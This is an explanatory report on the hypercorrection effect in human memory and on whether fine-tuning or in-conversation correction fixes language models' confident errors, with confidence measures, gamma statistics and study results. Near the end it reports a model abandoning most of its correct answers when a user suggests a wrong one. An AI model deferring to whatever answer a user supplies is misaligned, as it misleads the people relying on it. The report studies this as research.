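# Hypercorrection and the Training Away of Confident Errors in Language Models

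## The question, and how a model's confidence is measured

In research on human memory, hypercorrection is the finding that when people learn the right answer after a mistake, they correct their confident errors more often than their unsure ones. Suppose a student is certain that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. (The Earth is nearest in early January; the tilt of its axis causes the seasons.) The same student guesses that Lake Victoria is the deepest lake in the world, when the answer is Lake Baikal. A teacher corrects both. On a later test, confident errors like the one about the seasons are, on average, more likely to have been corrected, even though firm beliefs seem harder to change. Metcalfe and Eich (2019), in *Memory and truth*, trace the result through studies of children, young adults and, to a lesser extent, older adults, and base their own experiments on a design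 by Butterfield and Metcalfe.

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, also make confident errors. Developers can train a model further on the right answers to questions it got wrong, which is called corrective fine-tuning. This report asks whether the same fine-tuning fixes confident errors more or less often than unsure ones, and whether the fixes last through other training. The answers matter to anyone choosing training data for honesty, because a confident error gives the user no warning. No published study appears to have run the human experiment on a fine-tuned model, so most of the evidence is indirect. Confidence is also harder to define for a program than it sounds.

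### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08.

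The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model might put most of its probability on "Charles" and then, once "Charles" is added, on "Darwin". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same answer each time. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the answers vary.

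These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text, and a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly shifts the weights so as to reduce a penalty, the loss. The standard loss is cross-entropy. For a single token it comes down to

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the correct next token).

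With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 for a correct token at probability .44, 2.53 at .08 and 4.61 at .01. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples. An example to correct the error about the seasons would be the question followed by "the tilt of the Earth's axis", and training would make those words more probable after that question. The wrong answer doesn't appear in the simplified formula, but it becomes less probable because the probabilities must still add up to one.

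Telling a chatbot in conversation that it is wrong differs from training it. Jurafsky and Martin note that a prompt changes the context and the activity inside the network but not the weights. A new conversation therefore starts with the same weights and the same error.

### Corrections, refusals and edits

Refusal training uses the same loss but makes "I don't know" the target instead of the right answer. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, a study of highly confident errors, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prepared such data by assigning that phrase to questions the model had answered wrongly and keeping the correct answers for the rest. A model can do well at this without learning any new facts, because the same phrase is the target for every question it should decline. A model might therefore keep making an error after refusal training but learn the right answer when trained on it,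 or the reverse.

Knowledge editing tries to change particular facts in a model, often by computing a change to a small part of its weights. Most tests of editing methods use counterfactual edits, which replace a true fact with a false one, for example by making Lyon the capital of France. Testers can then be fairly sure that the model was not already giving the new answer. But such an edit does the opposite of correcting an error. Replacing "Paris" conflicts with all the other training text that agrees with "Paris", while much of the training text supports replacing "distance from the Sun".

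Corrective fine-tuning and counterfactual editing are both overwriting updates, meaning they replace an association the model already holds. Evidence about one may apply to the other, but it isn't safe to assume that it does.

### Four measures of confidence

**Answer probability** is calculated from the token probabilities. Suppose a model answers the question about the seasons in two tokens, with probabilities of .9 and .4. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the usual formula, the product of the token probabilities, which here is .36. The product shrinks with every extra token, so many researchers, including Xu and colleagues, use the geometric mean instead, which here is .6. Both versions have a weakness that Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which is that paraphrases of the same answer split the probability.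 "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" each get only part of it, so a model can look unsure of a fact when it is unsure only of the wording.

**Agreement across samples** gets round some of this. The researcher asks the same question several times with sampling switched on and counts how often the commonest answer turns up. If eight answers out of ten blame the Earth's distance from the Sun, agreement is .8. With multiple-choice questions there is no need to sample, because the probabilities of the options are available directly. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, compute a close relative of agreement this way:

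consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's distribution over them, a measure of how spread out it is. The score is 0 when every option is equally probable and 1 when a single option takes everything.

**Stated confidence** is what the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is, for example "Distance from the Sun, 95%". Xu and colleagues tried asking for it together with the question and in a separate prompt that shows the model its earlier answer. Some researchers ask for a phrase instead of a number. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" for probabilities below .1 to "Almost certain" for those above .9.

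**P(True)** is the probability a model gives to the token "True" when it is shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is true or false. Like answer probability, it comes from the model's token probabilities, but it concerns a judgment on the answer, so it doesn't depend on how many ways the answer can be phrased. Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who introduced the measure, found it well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, meaning that answers scored at .7 were right about 70% of the time. It was less reliable without examples.

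### How far the measures disagree

The choice between these measures can affect which errors count as confident. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters (weights), on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. The model got 39.8% of the questions wrong. The researchers called an error highly confident if the model's confidence in it exceeded its average confidence in its correct answers. They classified 20.8% of the errors as highly confident when they used answer probability, and 77.8% when they used stated confidence, with the model asked for its answer and a percentage together.

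Both counts used the same answers. Given the sizes of the two groups, at least 73% of the errors in the larger group are not in the smaller one. If two experimenters trained this model on its "confident errors", one selecting them by stated confidence and the other by answer probability, they would mostly be using different questions.

Agreement and P(True) fell in between, at 32.1% and 48.6%. Stated confidence is not always the most lenient of the four measures, because their order changes from model to model. In the 72-billion-parameter version of the same model, stated confidence flagged 29.8% of errors and P(True) flagged 71.9%, so no fixed conversion from one measure to another will work.

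Another problem with stated confidence is that in smaller open models it is often high regardless of the question. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above confidence read from token probabilities. Yax and colleagues asked ten models of modest size to estimate their accuracy before answering, and found a correlation of only .04 between the estimates and actual accuracy. Such ratings may also be poor at separating firmly held errors from tentative ones, although neither study tested this.

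Even a single measure of confidence can give different results depending on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text that preceded them when measuring the answer probability. Averaged over four sets of questions, this probability was .149 after a bare question and .732 inside the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed, and the chance that a right answer scored above a wrong one rose from .568 to .757, where guessing would give .5. Hypercorrection is the claim that errors made with higher confidence get corrected more often, so it depends on this ranking. A change of prompt could therefore strengthen or weaken the apparent effect with no change in the training.

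*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) followed several measures through the same conversations and concluded that papers that calibrate different ones and call them all "confidence" are not reporting comparable numbers. That seems right, and it means that anyone making a claim about confident errors in models has to say which measure they used. Stated confidence most resembles the rating that psychologists collect from people. Answer probability is closest to what training acts on, but it requires access to token probabilities, which the companies behind closed models do not always provide. Agreement has the advantage of describing behaviour. Yax and colleagues found many questions on which a model reliably chose the same wrong option, and a user who asked such a question again would most likely get the same error.

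### What counts as a correction

A test straight after training shows whether the model now gives the right answer. A test after a delay, or after further training on something else, can turn out in three ways for an item that training had corrected:

- the model still gives the right answer ("the tilt of the Earth's axis");
- the original error returns ("distance from the Sun");
- a different error appears ("changes in the Sun's brightness").

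Plain accuracy lumps the last two together. So does the "stay-wrong" category in Tran's study, which covers any item answered wrongly on both tests, even if the wrong answers differ. The distinction matters for durability. If the original error returns, the old association probably survived the correction and became dominant again. A different error suggests general damage or forgetting, not a particular tendency to return to the old answer. *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011) reports that confident errors do come back in people, so a study of models that records only right and wrong would miss the most interesting case. Answers of "I don't know" fit none of the three groups and should be counted separately.

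Psychologists usually summarise hypercorrection with the gamma correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Take five errors, with invented figures:

| Wrong answer | Confidence | Corrected? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the Sun causes the seasons | 95 | Yes |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | 80 | Yes |
| Venus has one moon | 50 | No |
| Thomas Edison invented the telephone | 30 | Yes |
| Lake Victoria is the deepest lake | 10 | No |

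Gamma compares the items two at a time and uses only pairs in which one error was corrected and the other was not. There are six such pairs here. In five of them, the corrected error had the higher confidence. In the sixth, Edison and Venus, the less confident error was corrected. Gamma is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum, (5 − 1) / (5 + 1), or about .67. A result above zero means hypercorrection. If training had failed on the seasons and Sydney and fixed the other three, the uncorrected error would have had the higher confidence in all six pairs, and gamma would be −1.

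Real values are smaller. In the first experiment of Metcalfe and Eich, 29 students answered 64 general-knowledge questions, and the average gamma between confidence in an error and later recall of the right answer was .29. This means that in roughly 65 of every 100 usable pairs, students later recalled the right answer for the error they had been more confident in. The experiment also included a human counterpart of the counterfactual edit. When students answered correctly, the researchers gave them a plausible false answer to remember. Gamma was then .11, which was not reliably above zero. The difference between .29 and .11 could be due to chance, so this experiment alone does not prove that people treat the two cases differently, but it is a reason for caution about interpreting counterfactual edits as corrections.

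Gamma has limitations that matter more for models than for people. It reflects which errors training fixed, not how many. It also drops ties, so a model that states 95% for nearly every answer leaves few pairs to compare. If fine-tuning is heavy enough to fix every item in the training set, gamma is undefined. To avoid this, an experimenter would have to stop training while some errors remained, or test on reworded questions or after a delay.

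### Comparing unlike questions

Even with an agreed measure and a clean count of outcomes, a comparison of confident and unsure errors has a basic weakness, because the two kinds of error come from different questions. Any other difference between those questions could produce the result.

If fine-tuning corrects confident errors more easily than unsure ones, the cause could be the difficulty of the questions or how often the facts appear in the training text. The cause of the seasons is widely taught in school, so the training text probably includes both the misconception and its refutation many times. It may include almost nothing, right or wrong, about the birthplace of a minor poet, on which a model makes an unsure error. If fine-tuning fixed the error about the seasons more easily, the familiarity of the right answer might explain it, and the model's confidence in the wrong answer might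 have no effect.

The most direct problem is that equally confident errors can differ in how probable the right answer already was. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, each with a probability of .90. If the right answer has a probability of .08 for one question and .0001 for the other, the cross-entropy loss on the right answer is 2.5 in the first case and 9.2 in the second. Unsure errors vary in the same way. When a wrong answer has a probability of .20, the right one may have a probability of .18 or .0001. A high probability for the wrong answer limits how probable the right one can be, but the right answer's probability can still vary widely below that limit.

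Researchers studying people have faced a version of this problem. Sitzman, Rhodes and Tauber (2013), in *Prior knowledge is more predictive of error correction than subjective confidence*, raised the possibility that confidence merely accompanies knowledge of the subject, and that this knowledge is what helps people correct their errors. They found that knowledge was the better predictor. Fazio (2010), in *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect*, examined the questions and found that "tricky" ones did not cause the effect. The two results are compatible, since a question can be free of tricks and still be about a subject the person knows well.

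Researchers who study models have options that psychologists lack. They can measure the probability a model assigns to the right answer before any training, and compare only errors with matching probabilities. They can also train the same false answer into identical copies of one model, to a different strength in each, and then apply the same correction to every copy, so that the strength of the error varies while the question stays the same.

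## Experiments on people, tested at once and after a delay

In their first experiment on hypercorrection, in 2001, Butterfield and Metcalfe found that people corrected confident errors more readily than other errors. They had predicted the opposite, as they explain in *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (2006), and memory research gave them good reason to. Experiments since the 1890s had shown that an old association interferes with learning a new one, and people tend to be most confident in the answers that come to mind most easily, so confident errors should have been the hardest to replace.

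Kulhavy, Yekovich and Dyer had already reported in *Feedback and response confidence* (1976) that people spent longer on feedback after a confident error than after an unsure one. Metcalfe and Eich count this paper among those in which people also remembered the right answer better after a confident error.

### The first experiment

In the experiment Butterfield and Metcalfe published in 2001, participants answered general-knowledge questions, such as which poison Socrates took at his execution, and rated their confidence in each answer. Whenever someone got a question wrong, the researchers showed them the right answer. About five minutes later they asked some of the questions again. This time each participant wrote down three possible answers and put a star beside the one they thought correct. The researchers used the list to see whether the old error still came to mind and the star to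 see whether the person had learned the right answer.

The average gamma correlation between confidence in an error and its later correction was .36. The two researchers collected further data with this design and presented them the same year. The percentages are averages over the 23 participants who made errors at all three levels of confidence.

| Confidence in the original error | Right answer at retest | Original error still on the list |
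|---|---|---|
| Low | 61% | 51% |
| Medium | 81% | 86% |
| High | 87% | 77% |

Correcting a confident error did not remove it from memory. A few minutes after the feedback, participants wrote down the right answer for 87% of the questions they had confidently gotten wrong and the old error for 77%, so they must have listed both for at least 64%. Butterfield and Metcalfe found that when both answers came to mind, people nearly always chose the right one.

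Remembering the old error might even have helped people recall the correction, as in "I said Sydney, and it turned out to be Canberra." Butterfield and Metcalfe found in their 2001 data that participants were on average 14% more likely to answer correctly when the old error was on their list. But hypercorrection was about as strong for questions where the error did not come to mind (gamma .41) as for those where it did (.37), so remembering the error can explain little of the effect.

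### Surprise and attention

The 2006 experiments tested the explanation that people pay more attention to feedback when it surprises them. Someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia is more surprised to read "Canberra" than someone who was guessing. If the surprise takes up attention, the person should be worse at noticing anything else at the same moment.

Butterfield and Metcalfe measured this with a faint tone lasting a tenth of a second. Participants answered questions from a pool of 619 and pressed the space bar whenever they heard the tone. The right answer stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds, and if a tone accompanied it, the tone began within the first half-second. After two minutes on another task, participants took an unannounced retest on the questions they had got wrong.

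The 36 students in the analysis missed more tones while reading corrections to errors they had made with more confidence (gamma = −.22 between confidence and hearing the tone). They were also more likely to correct an error later if they had missed the tone while reading its correction (gamma = −.31 between hearing the tone and correcting the error). After right answers, the pattern reversed, and students missed more tones when they had been less sure (gamma = .35). This fits the surprise explanation well, because learning that a wild guess was right is also surprising.

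The design was flawed because a tone accompanied the feedback to every confident error but only a quarter of the unsure ones, and participants might have adapted to this. In a second experiment, with 39 students, the researchers played the tone during a random three-quarters of all feedback. The three correlations hardly changed, at −.21, −.30 and .38.

Hypercorrection was modest in both experiments. Students corrected 82% of confident errors and 73% of unsure ones in the first (gamma = .13), and 77% and 67% in the second (gamma = .16). They learned the answers to only 48% of the questions they had left blank, but people presumably leave blank the questions they know least about, so this doesn't show that guessing caused the better learning. The tone results don't establish causation either, because the researchers observed attention but did not control it. Interest in a subject, for example,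 could have made students both miss the tone and remember the answer.

Separate support comes from memory for how the feedback looked. In *Surprising feedback improves later memory* (2009), Fazio and Marsh showed corrections in coloured letters and found that people remembered the colour better when the correction followed a confident error. Knowing a lot about Australia doesn't directly help someone remember that "Canberra" was green, so this effect seems to come from attention. In two related experiments in her thesis, Fazio found that people remembered the source of the feedback better both after confident errors and after correct answers they had been unsure of. She concluded that hypercorrection comes from the gap between what people expect and what they are shown. Another of her experiments found hypercorrection with false memories of events, so it is not confined to trivia.

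People who correct a confident error also tend to become confident in the right answer, at least in the short run. *Knowledge acquisition is governed by striatal prediction errors* (2018) used prediction error, the gap between an expectation and the outcome, which is large when a person is confident and wrong. Twenty people took a recall test twice. When they had learned the right answer, their average confidence in it was 74% if the original prediction error had been large and about 59% if it had been small.

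*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (2023), a review of research on testing and feedback, treats hypercorrection as an established effect and relates it to theories in which people learn more when their expectations are further from the truth. (In a language model, the closest thing to this surprise is the size of the gradient, which sets how far a training example moves the weights.) The review adds that people need to see the right answer, because telling them only whether they were right or wrong does not help much.

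### Knowing more about the subject

People are usually most confident about subjects they know well, and that knowledge could make a correction easier to learn. Suppose someone who knows European geography well says that Glasgow is the capital of Scotland. They probably already know a fair amount about Edinburgh, so they only have to connect a familiar name to the question. Someone who has never heard of either city has to learn the name as well.

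Butterfield and Metcalfe accepted that this played a part. Other researchers had already measured how many people could answer each question, and Butterfield and Metcalfe used that figure as a rough guide to how familiar the subject was. On easier questions, people were more confident in their errors (a correlation of .21) and more likely to correct them (.19). After allowing for difficulty, Butterfield and Metcalfe still found a correlation of .11 between confidence and correction, which was small but reliably above zero.

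They also compared different people who had made errors on the same question. Those who had been more confident were more likely to answer correctly later (gamma = .22). This partly avoids the problem of comparing unlike questions, because each question has the same difficulty for the group as a whole, but it does not account for differences between people. Someone who names Glasgow with great confidence may also know more about Scotland than someone who names it hesitantly.

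Sitzman and colleagues tried to separate confidence from knowledge in two ways. They first delayed the feedback after people rated their confidence. If surprise depends on remembering how confident one was, a long enough delay should weaken hypercorrection, but it would not change people's knowledge of the subject.

Delaying feedback by about six minutes made no difference. On an immediate retest, gamma was .48 with prompt feedback and .52 with delayed feedback. In another experiment, with 64 students, the researchers extended the delay to 25 minutes and tested how well students remembered their confidence ratings. After the researchers excluded ratings of zero, which are easy to remember, students recalled their confidence in an error to within ten points 94% of the time with prompt feedback and 56% of the time with delayed feedback. Gamma was nearly the same in both conditions, at .21 with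 prompt feedback and .19 with delayed feedback. Fazio also found that delaying feedback did not reduce the effect.

This is weaker evidence against surprise than it may seem. The students saw each question again with the delayed feedback, so anyone who still believed the answer was Glasgow could be surprised again without remembering their original confidence rating of 90. And although the students had forgotten many of their exact ratings, they still remembered well which answers they had been more confident in (gamma = .81 between recalled and original ratings).

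In the other, more direct approach, Sitzman and colleagues showed 32 students the right answer and then asked how far they had "known it all along", on a scale from 1 to 7. Averaged over prompt and delayed feedback, the gamma correlation between this rating and later correction was .71, compared with .27 for confidence. In a statistical model that included both ratings, each extra point of claimed knowledge raised the odds of a correction by 76% with prompt feedback and 87% with delayed feedback. Confidence had no reliable effect of its own with prompt feedback and a small one with delayed feedback. There, a rise of about 14 points on the 100-point confidence scale, comparable to one point on the 7-point scale, raised the odds by about 13%.

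The students judged their knowledge after seeing the answer, so their ratings may partly reflect hindsight. An answer that makes immediate sense may feel like something they already knew, and may be easy to remember for the same reason. However, there is evidence that people have at least some of the knowledge beforehand. In work by Metcalfe and Finn, which Metcalfe and Eich summarise, people who had made a confident error were more likely to find the right answer on a second guess, to pick it from a list and to work it out from clues before anyone had told them what it was.

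Butterfield and Metcalfe found that people were more confident in their errors on easier questions. In Sitzman's experiment, confidence in errors did not vary with difficulty, although students corrected far more errors on easy questions. The results may differ because the experiments used different sets of questions, one of 72 and the other of several hundred. Confidence is therefore an unreliable proxy for a question's difficulty.

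Classroom results fit the knowledge explanation. *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018) describes a study in which college students in an introductory horticulture course answered questions on the course material, received feedback and took a later test. The students showed hypercorrection, and those who knew more to begin with tended both to be more confident in their errors and to correct them better. This extends the effect beyond trivia, but it also shows how hard it is to separate confidence from knowledge outside a laboratory.

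Sitzman and colleagues suggest that knowledge may be what draws attention, and say that their results do not rule out attention as the immediate cause of a correction. Someone who knows a subject well has more reason to be surprised by a mistake in it, and more knowledge to connect the right answer to.

Older adults show a weaker hypercorrection effect than younger people. In unpublished work that Butterfield and Metcalfe describe in a footnote, older adults were also more likely to repeat their confident errors on the retest. Lack of knowledge seems an unlikely reason, since older people usually know at least as much general trivia as students. Butterfield and Metcalfe suggest that long-standing errors may be harder to change in older people. If so, the strength of the old answer does matter, as originally predicted.

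### When the feedback is false

All these experiments gave people true feedback. Metcalfe and Eich also gave them false feedback, which let them test whether people readily replace any confident answer or only a wrong one. Their first experiment didn't settle this, so it also left open how much we can learn about corrections from counterfactual edits. Four more experiments gave clearer results.

The students saw each piece of feedback in red for two seconds and were told to learn it whether or not it matched their own answer. They then took a test in which they had to give the word in red and, later in the same session, another in which they had to give the true answer. A student who had correctly named Georgia as the largest state east of the Mississippi and then seen "Texas" in red should answer "Texas" on the first of these tests and "Georgia" on the second.

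In Experiments 1 and 2, true feedback always followed errors and false feedback always followed right answers. In Experiments 3 to 5, the feedback was randomly true or false, so some students who had made an error were shown another wrong answer. In Experiments 2 and 5, students also saw a message stating whether the word in red was true, and in Experiment 5 they learned the right answer if the word was false. The table gives the average gamma between a student's original confidence and success on each test.

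| Experiment | Told if feedback was true | Error, true feedback: recalls red word | Error, false feedback: recalls red word | Right answer, false feedback: recalls red word | Error, true feedback: gives true answer later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | .29 | – | .11 | .08 |
| 2 | Yes | .27 | – | .02 | .25 |
| 3 | No | .26 | .40 | .09 | .10 |
| 4 | No | .32 | .12 | −.17 | .10 |
| 5 | Yes | .39 | .19 | −.01 | .35 |

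Hypercorrection appeared every time students had made an error and saw the right answer, but never when they had been right and saw a wrong one. In Experiment 4, which had the most students (40) and the most questions (128), the surer students had been of a right answer, the less likely they were to remember the wrong one they then saw. The difference between the two situations was statistically significant both in Experiments 1 and 2 combined and in Experiments 3 to 5 combined.

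The researchers found no significant difference between the true and false answers on a statistical measure of how closely words are related, so the false answers were not simply harder to associate with the questions. Students also learned the false answers. In Experiment 1 they recalled 68% of the false answers that had followed right answers, compared with 58% of the true answers that had followed errors. But they were no better at recalling the false answers to questions they had first answered with confidence.

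On the later test in Experiment 1, after a single false message, students gave the true answer to only 60% of the questions they had originally answered correctly. These were mostly answers they had been confident in (gamma .52). Students gave the true answer 85% of the time in Experiment 2, where a message had warned them that the feedback was false, and 99% of the time in Experiment 5. Confident correct answers therefore resisted replacement, as the old theories of interference had predicted confident errors would.

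These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest form of either explanation of hypercorrection. If surprise were enough, a student who was sure of "Georgia" should have remembered "Texas" particularly well. If half-knowing the right answer were enough, false feedback after an error should not have produced hypercorrection, since the student had no earlier reason to connect the false answer with the question. Yet hypercorrection appeared in all three experiments that gave false feedback after errors. Broad knowledge of a subject might make any plausible answer easier to learn, but then it should also have helped students remember false feedback given after right answers.

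Metcalfe and Eich propose that people quickly check the feedback against what else they know. A student who answers "Minnesota" and sees "Georgia" may realise that Minnesota is too far west, and accept the correction. A student who answers "Georgia" and sees "Texas" knows that Texas is on the wrong side of the river, and does not accept it as true. A student who answers "Minnesota" and sees "Texas" may be vague about where the river runs but know that Texas is very big, and so may accept a second wrong answer. The example is hypothetical and the researchers did not test the checking directly, but their proposal accounts for the most worrying result, that people who are confidently wrong are especially open to another falsehood. In Experiments 3 and 4, students who had made an error and then received false feedback later gave the true answer only 2% to 3% of the time.

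Doubt about the feedback also seems to have made hypercorrection less durable. The values in the last column of the table are between .08 and .10 in the three experiments where students could not be sure that the red word was true, and .25 or more in the two where they could. Of the three low values, only the one in Experiment 4 was reliably above zero. The researchers attributed the weak effect in Experiment 1 to this uncertainty. The comparison between experiments is suggestive at best, because they tested separate groups of students. But ordinary hypercorrection experiments always give true feedback, so they may show a more lasting effect than people would get from a source they only half trust.

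### A week later

People retain fewer corrections after longer delays. When Sitzman and colleagues retested students after two days, the students corrected 51% of the errors that had received prompt feedback, compared with 65% in a separate group tested the same day. Students were still more likely to correct errors they had made with higher confidence (gamma = .38).

In *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, Butler, Fazio and Marsh asked people general-knowledge questions about science, had them rate their confidence and showed them the right answers. Half the people answered the same questions again immediately and half after a week. The group that waited corrected fewer of their errors, but still corrected confident errors more often than less confident ones. The researchers also looked at which wrong answers people gave.

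When people failed to correct an error on the later test, however, they sometimes repeated their original answer, and they were more likely to do so if they had been confident in it.

Confident errors can be corrected more often than unconfident ones and also repeated more often, as invented counts for 100 errors of each kind illustrate.

| After one week | Confident errors | Unsure errors |
|---|---|---|
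| Right answer | 60 | 50 |
| Original error again | 20 | 15 |
| A different error, or no answer | 20 | 35 |

Confident errors have higher figures than unsure ones in the first two rows because they are much rarer in the third. People who forget the correction to an unsure error may make a new guess or give up, whereas those who forget the correction to a confident error still remember their old answer. With these counts, gamma is positive for both correction (.20) and repetition (.17). When people still got a question wrong, they repeated their original error half the time if they had been confident in it and 30% of the time if they had been unsure.

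An experimenter who marked answers only as right or wrong would count 40 failures among the confident errors and 50 among the unsure ones, and would report a better result for the confident errors. That could mislead someone who has to act on the answer, because the 40 failures include 20 old errors and 20 new ones, while the 50 include 15 old and 35 new. Which result is better depends on how much harm each error does.

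Half of the group took the retest immediately and the other half took it a week later, so the experiment did not observe any error returning. Someone who gave an error after a week might never have corrected it. This probably doesn't explain all the repeated errors, because the people who took the immediate retest corrected more of theirs. If the two halves were otherwise alike, people had learned and then forgotten the corrections for some of the errors they repeated after a week. The comparison does not show which errors these were.

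Fazio had reported a more encouraging result a year earlier. According to her thesis, people who corrected confident errors after feedback still gave the correct answers a week later. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different sets of errors. Fazio's result covers only errors that people had already corrected, and identifying those requires a test before the week begins. The 2011 results cover every error, including any for which people never learned the correct answer. The early test may also have strengthened the corrections, since recalling an answer is a form of practice.

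Psychologists need an early test to tell whether an error has returned or was never corrected, but that test gives people practice, which affects their later results. Language models avoid this problem because asking a model a question doesn't change its weights. An experimenter can therefore test the same items right after training and again later without giving the model any practice.

### Storage strength and retrieval strength

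*A New Theory of Disuse and an Old Theory of Stimulus Fluctuation* (1992), by Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, offers a way to understand how a corrected error can come back. The Bjorks give every memory two strengths. Storage strength is how thoroughly a person has learned something. It builds up with use and, in the theory, never declines. Retrieval strength is how easily the memory comes to mind at the moment. It can rise quickly, and it falls when the memory goes unused or other memories compete with it, though more slowly when storage strength is high.

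An address where someone lived for ten years has high storage strength, although they may struggle to recall the postcode a decade after moving. A hotel room number has low storage strength, even though a guest recalls it at once during the stay, and it is forgotten a month later.

A confident error is like the old address, because the person has probably given or thought of that answer many times. Seeing the right answer on the screen sharply raises its retrieval strength, so the person recalls it on a test a few minutes later. But a few seconds of feedback add little to its storage strength, so the right answer fades quickly. If it fades far enough, the old error again comes to mind most easily. An unsure error never had much of either strength, so the person is less likely to return to it.

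The theory is also consistent with hypercorrection after a week. If people who make confident errors tend to know the subject, the right answer may already have some storage strength from earlier learning, and will then fade more slowly than an unfamiliar one. On this view, the outcome depends on how well established both answers are. Confidence in the error is a partial indicator of each, which would explain why it predicts both correction and repetition.

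This explanation of the one-week results is plausible but untested, because nobody in that experiment measured the two strengths separately. The 2001 data are consistent with it in one respect, since most of the confident errors still came to mind minutes after the correction. But those data also suggest that people may remember both answers after a week and forget which was right. They could tell the answers apart almost perfectly at first, but that ability might fade sooner than their memory of the answers. Asking for three answers and a star after a week, instead of after five minutes, would help decide between the two accounts, because a person who had lost only that ability would still write down both answers.

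Both accounts imply that practice helps. In the Bjorks' theory, recalling an answer adds to its storage strength, and adds more when recall takes more effort, so it is better to practise after a person has begun to forget than immediately after the feedback. On the other account, practice would help by giving people more chances to remember which answer was right.

Metcalfe and Miele tested the idea on hypercorrection in 2014 and found, in the words of their subtitle, that prior testing "both enhances delayed performance and blocks the return of the errors". The early test may therefore partly explain why Fazio's corrections lasted. But people have to practise the right answer, since someone who recalls the old error and isn't corrected is practising the error.

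Corral and Carpenter (2022) have since studied long-term hypercorrection in the classroom, along with what they call return errors. The Learning Scientists' *Confident and Wrong*, a guide for teachers that draws on their paper, recommends treating exam review as a learning activity and letting students make mistakes that the teacher can then correct. Since people in the one-week experiment forgot some of the corrected answers, teachers would do well to repeat the questions some days after the review, starting with those that students had confidently got wrong.

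## Telling a model it is wrong within a conversation

A conversation with a chatbot can follow almost the same steps as the experiments on people. The experimenter asks a question, the model answers, and the experimenter gives the correct answer in the next message and then asks the question again. Confidence is easier to measure than in people, because the experimenter can calculate it from the token probabilities instead of asking for a rating.

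Correcting a model within a conversation differs from the human experiments at the retest. By then, the students could no longer see the right answer and had to remember it, whereas the model can copy the correction because it is still in the model's input. The correction is lost when the conversation ends, because the weights have not changed. In *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, Mouchon (2026) cleared a conversation that had contained fifty facts and then asked an ordinary model about each of them. The model got none right. Experiments that correct a model within a conversation can show how readily it accepts a correction, and whether that depends on its confidence, but not whether it has learned anything.

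### Asking again and supplying the answer

Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 200 TriviaQA questions. The model got 81 wrong, and it corrected none of them after a message asking it to answer again. Tran then tried several other messages on the same errors.

| What the model received next | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| The same request, repeated up to the fifth turn | 2 of 81 |
| The original question in a new chat | 0 of 81 |
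| An invitation to abstain if unsure | 0 of 81 |
| The right answer | 75% to 95%, depending on the wording |

The result for the new chat is unsurprising, since greedy decoding tends to give the same answer to the same prompt. When invited to abstain, the model abstained on 94% of its errors, but also on 62% of the questions it had been getting right.

Supplying the right answer repaired 77% of the errors even when Tran used a less common form of the name. Only about half of the new answers repeated that form exactly, so the model was not just copying the message. In planned replications with three more models, each message that did not give an answer repaired fewer than 15% of errors under the main scoring method, while supplying the right answer usually repaired around 90%. The exception was Mistral-7B, which often named the right answer but rejected it. A closer reading of its replies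 lowered its estimated repair rate from about 70% to between 25% and 55%.

Suggesting a false answer changed the model's answers nearly as often as suggesting the correct one. When Tran named the right answer without saying that the model was wrong, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 57 of its 81 errors (70%). When Tran named a plausible wrong answer in the same way, it lost 77 of its 119 right answers (65%). When Tran said only "I think that's wrong", the model corrected 12 errors and lost 71 right answers. The high repair rates are therefore due in large part to a general tendency to adopt whatever answer the user supplies.

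### What happened to confidence

Tran also measured how the model's confidence changed after each message. The figures below are average changes on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last two columns, the message also challenged the model's first answer.

| Measure | Asked again | Given the right answer | Given a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −.10 | −.15 | −.17 |
| Answer probability | +.14 | +.09 | +.02 |
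| P(True) | +.01 | .00 | −.26 |

After Tran supplied the right answers, accuracy rose from about 60% to 85%, but the model's stated confidence fell. Confidence fell whatever the user wrote, though other model families did not show this pattern. Answer probability rose even when the model only repeated an error, which Tran attributes to the ease of repeating text already in the conversation. Tests for hypercorrection should therefore measure confidence at the first answer, before feedback can change it.

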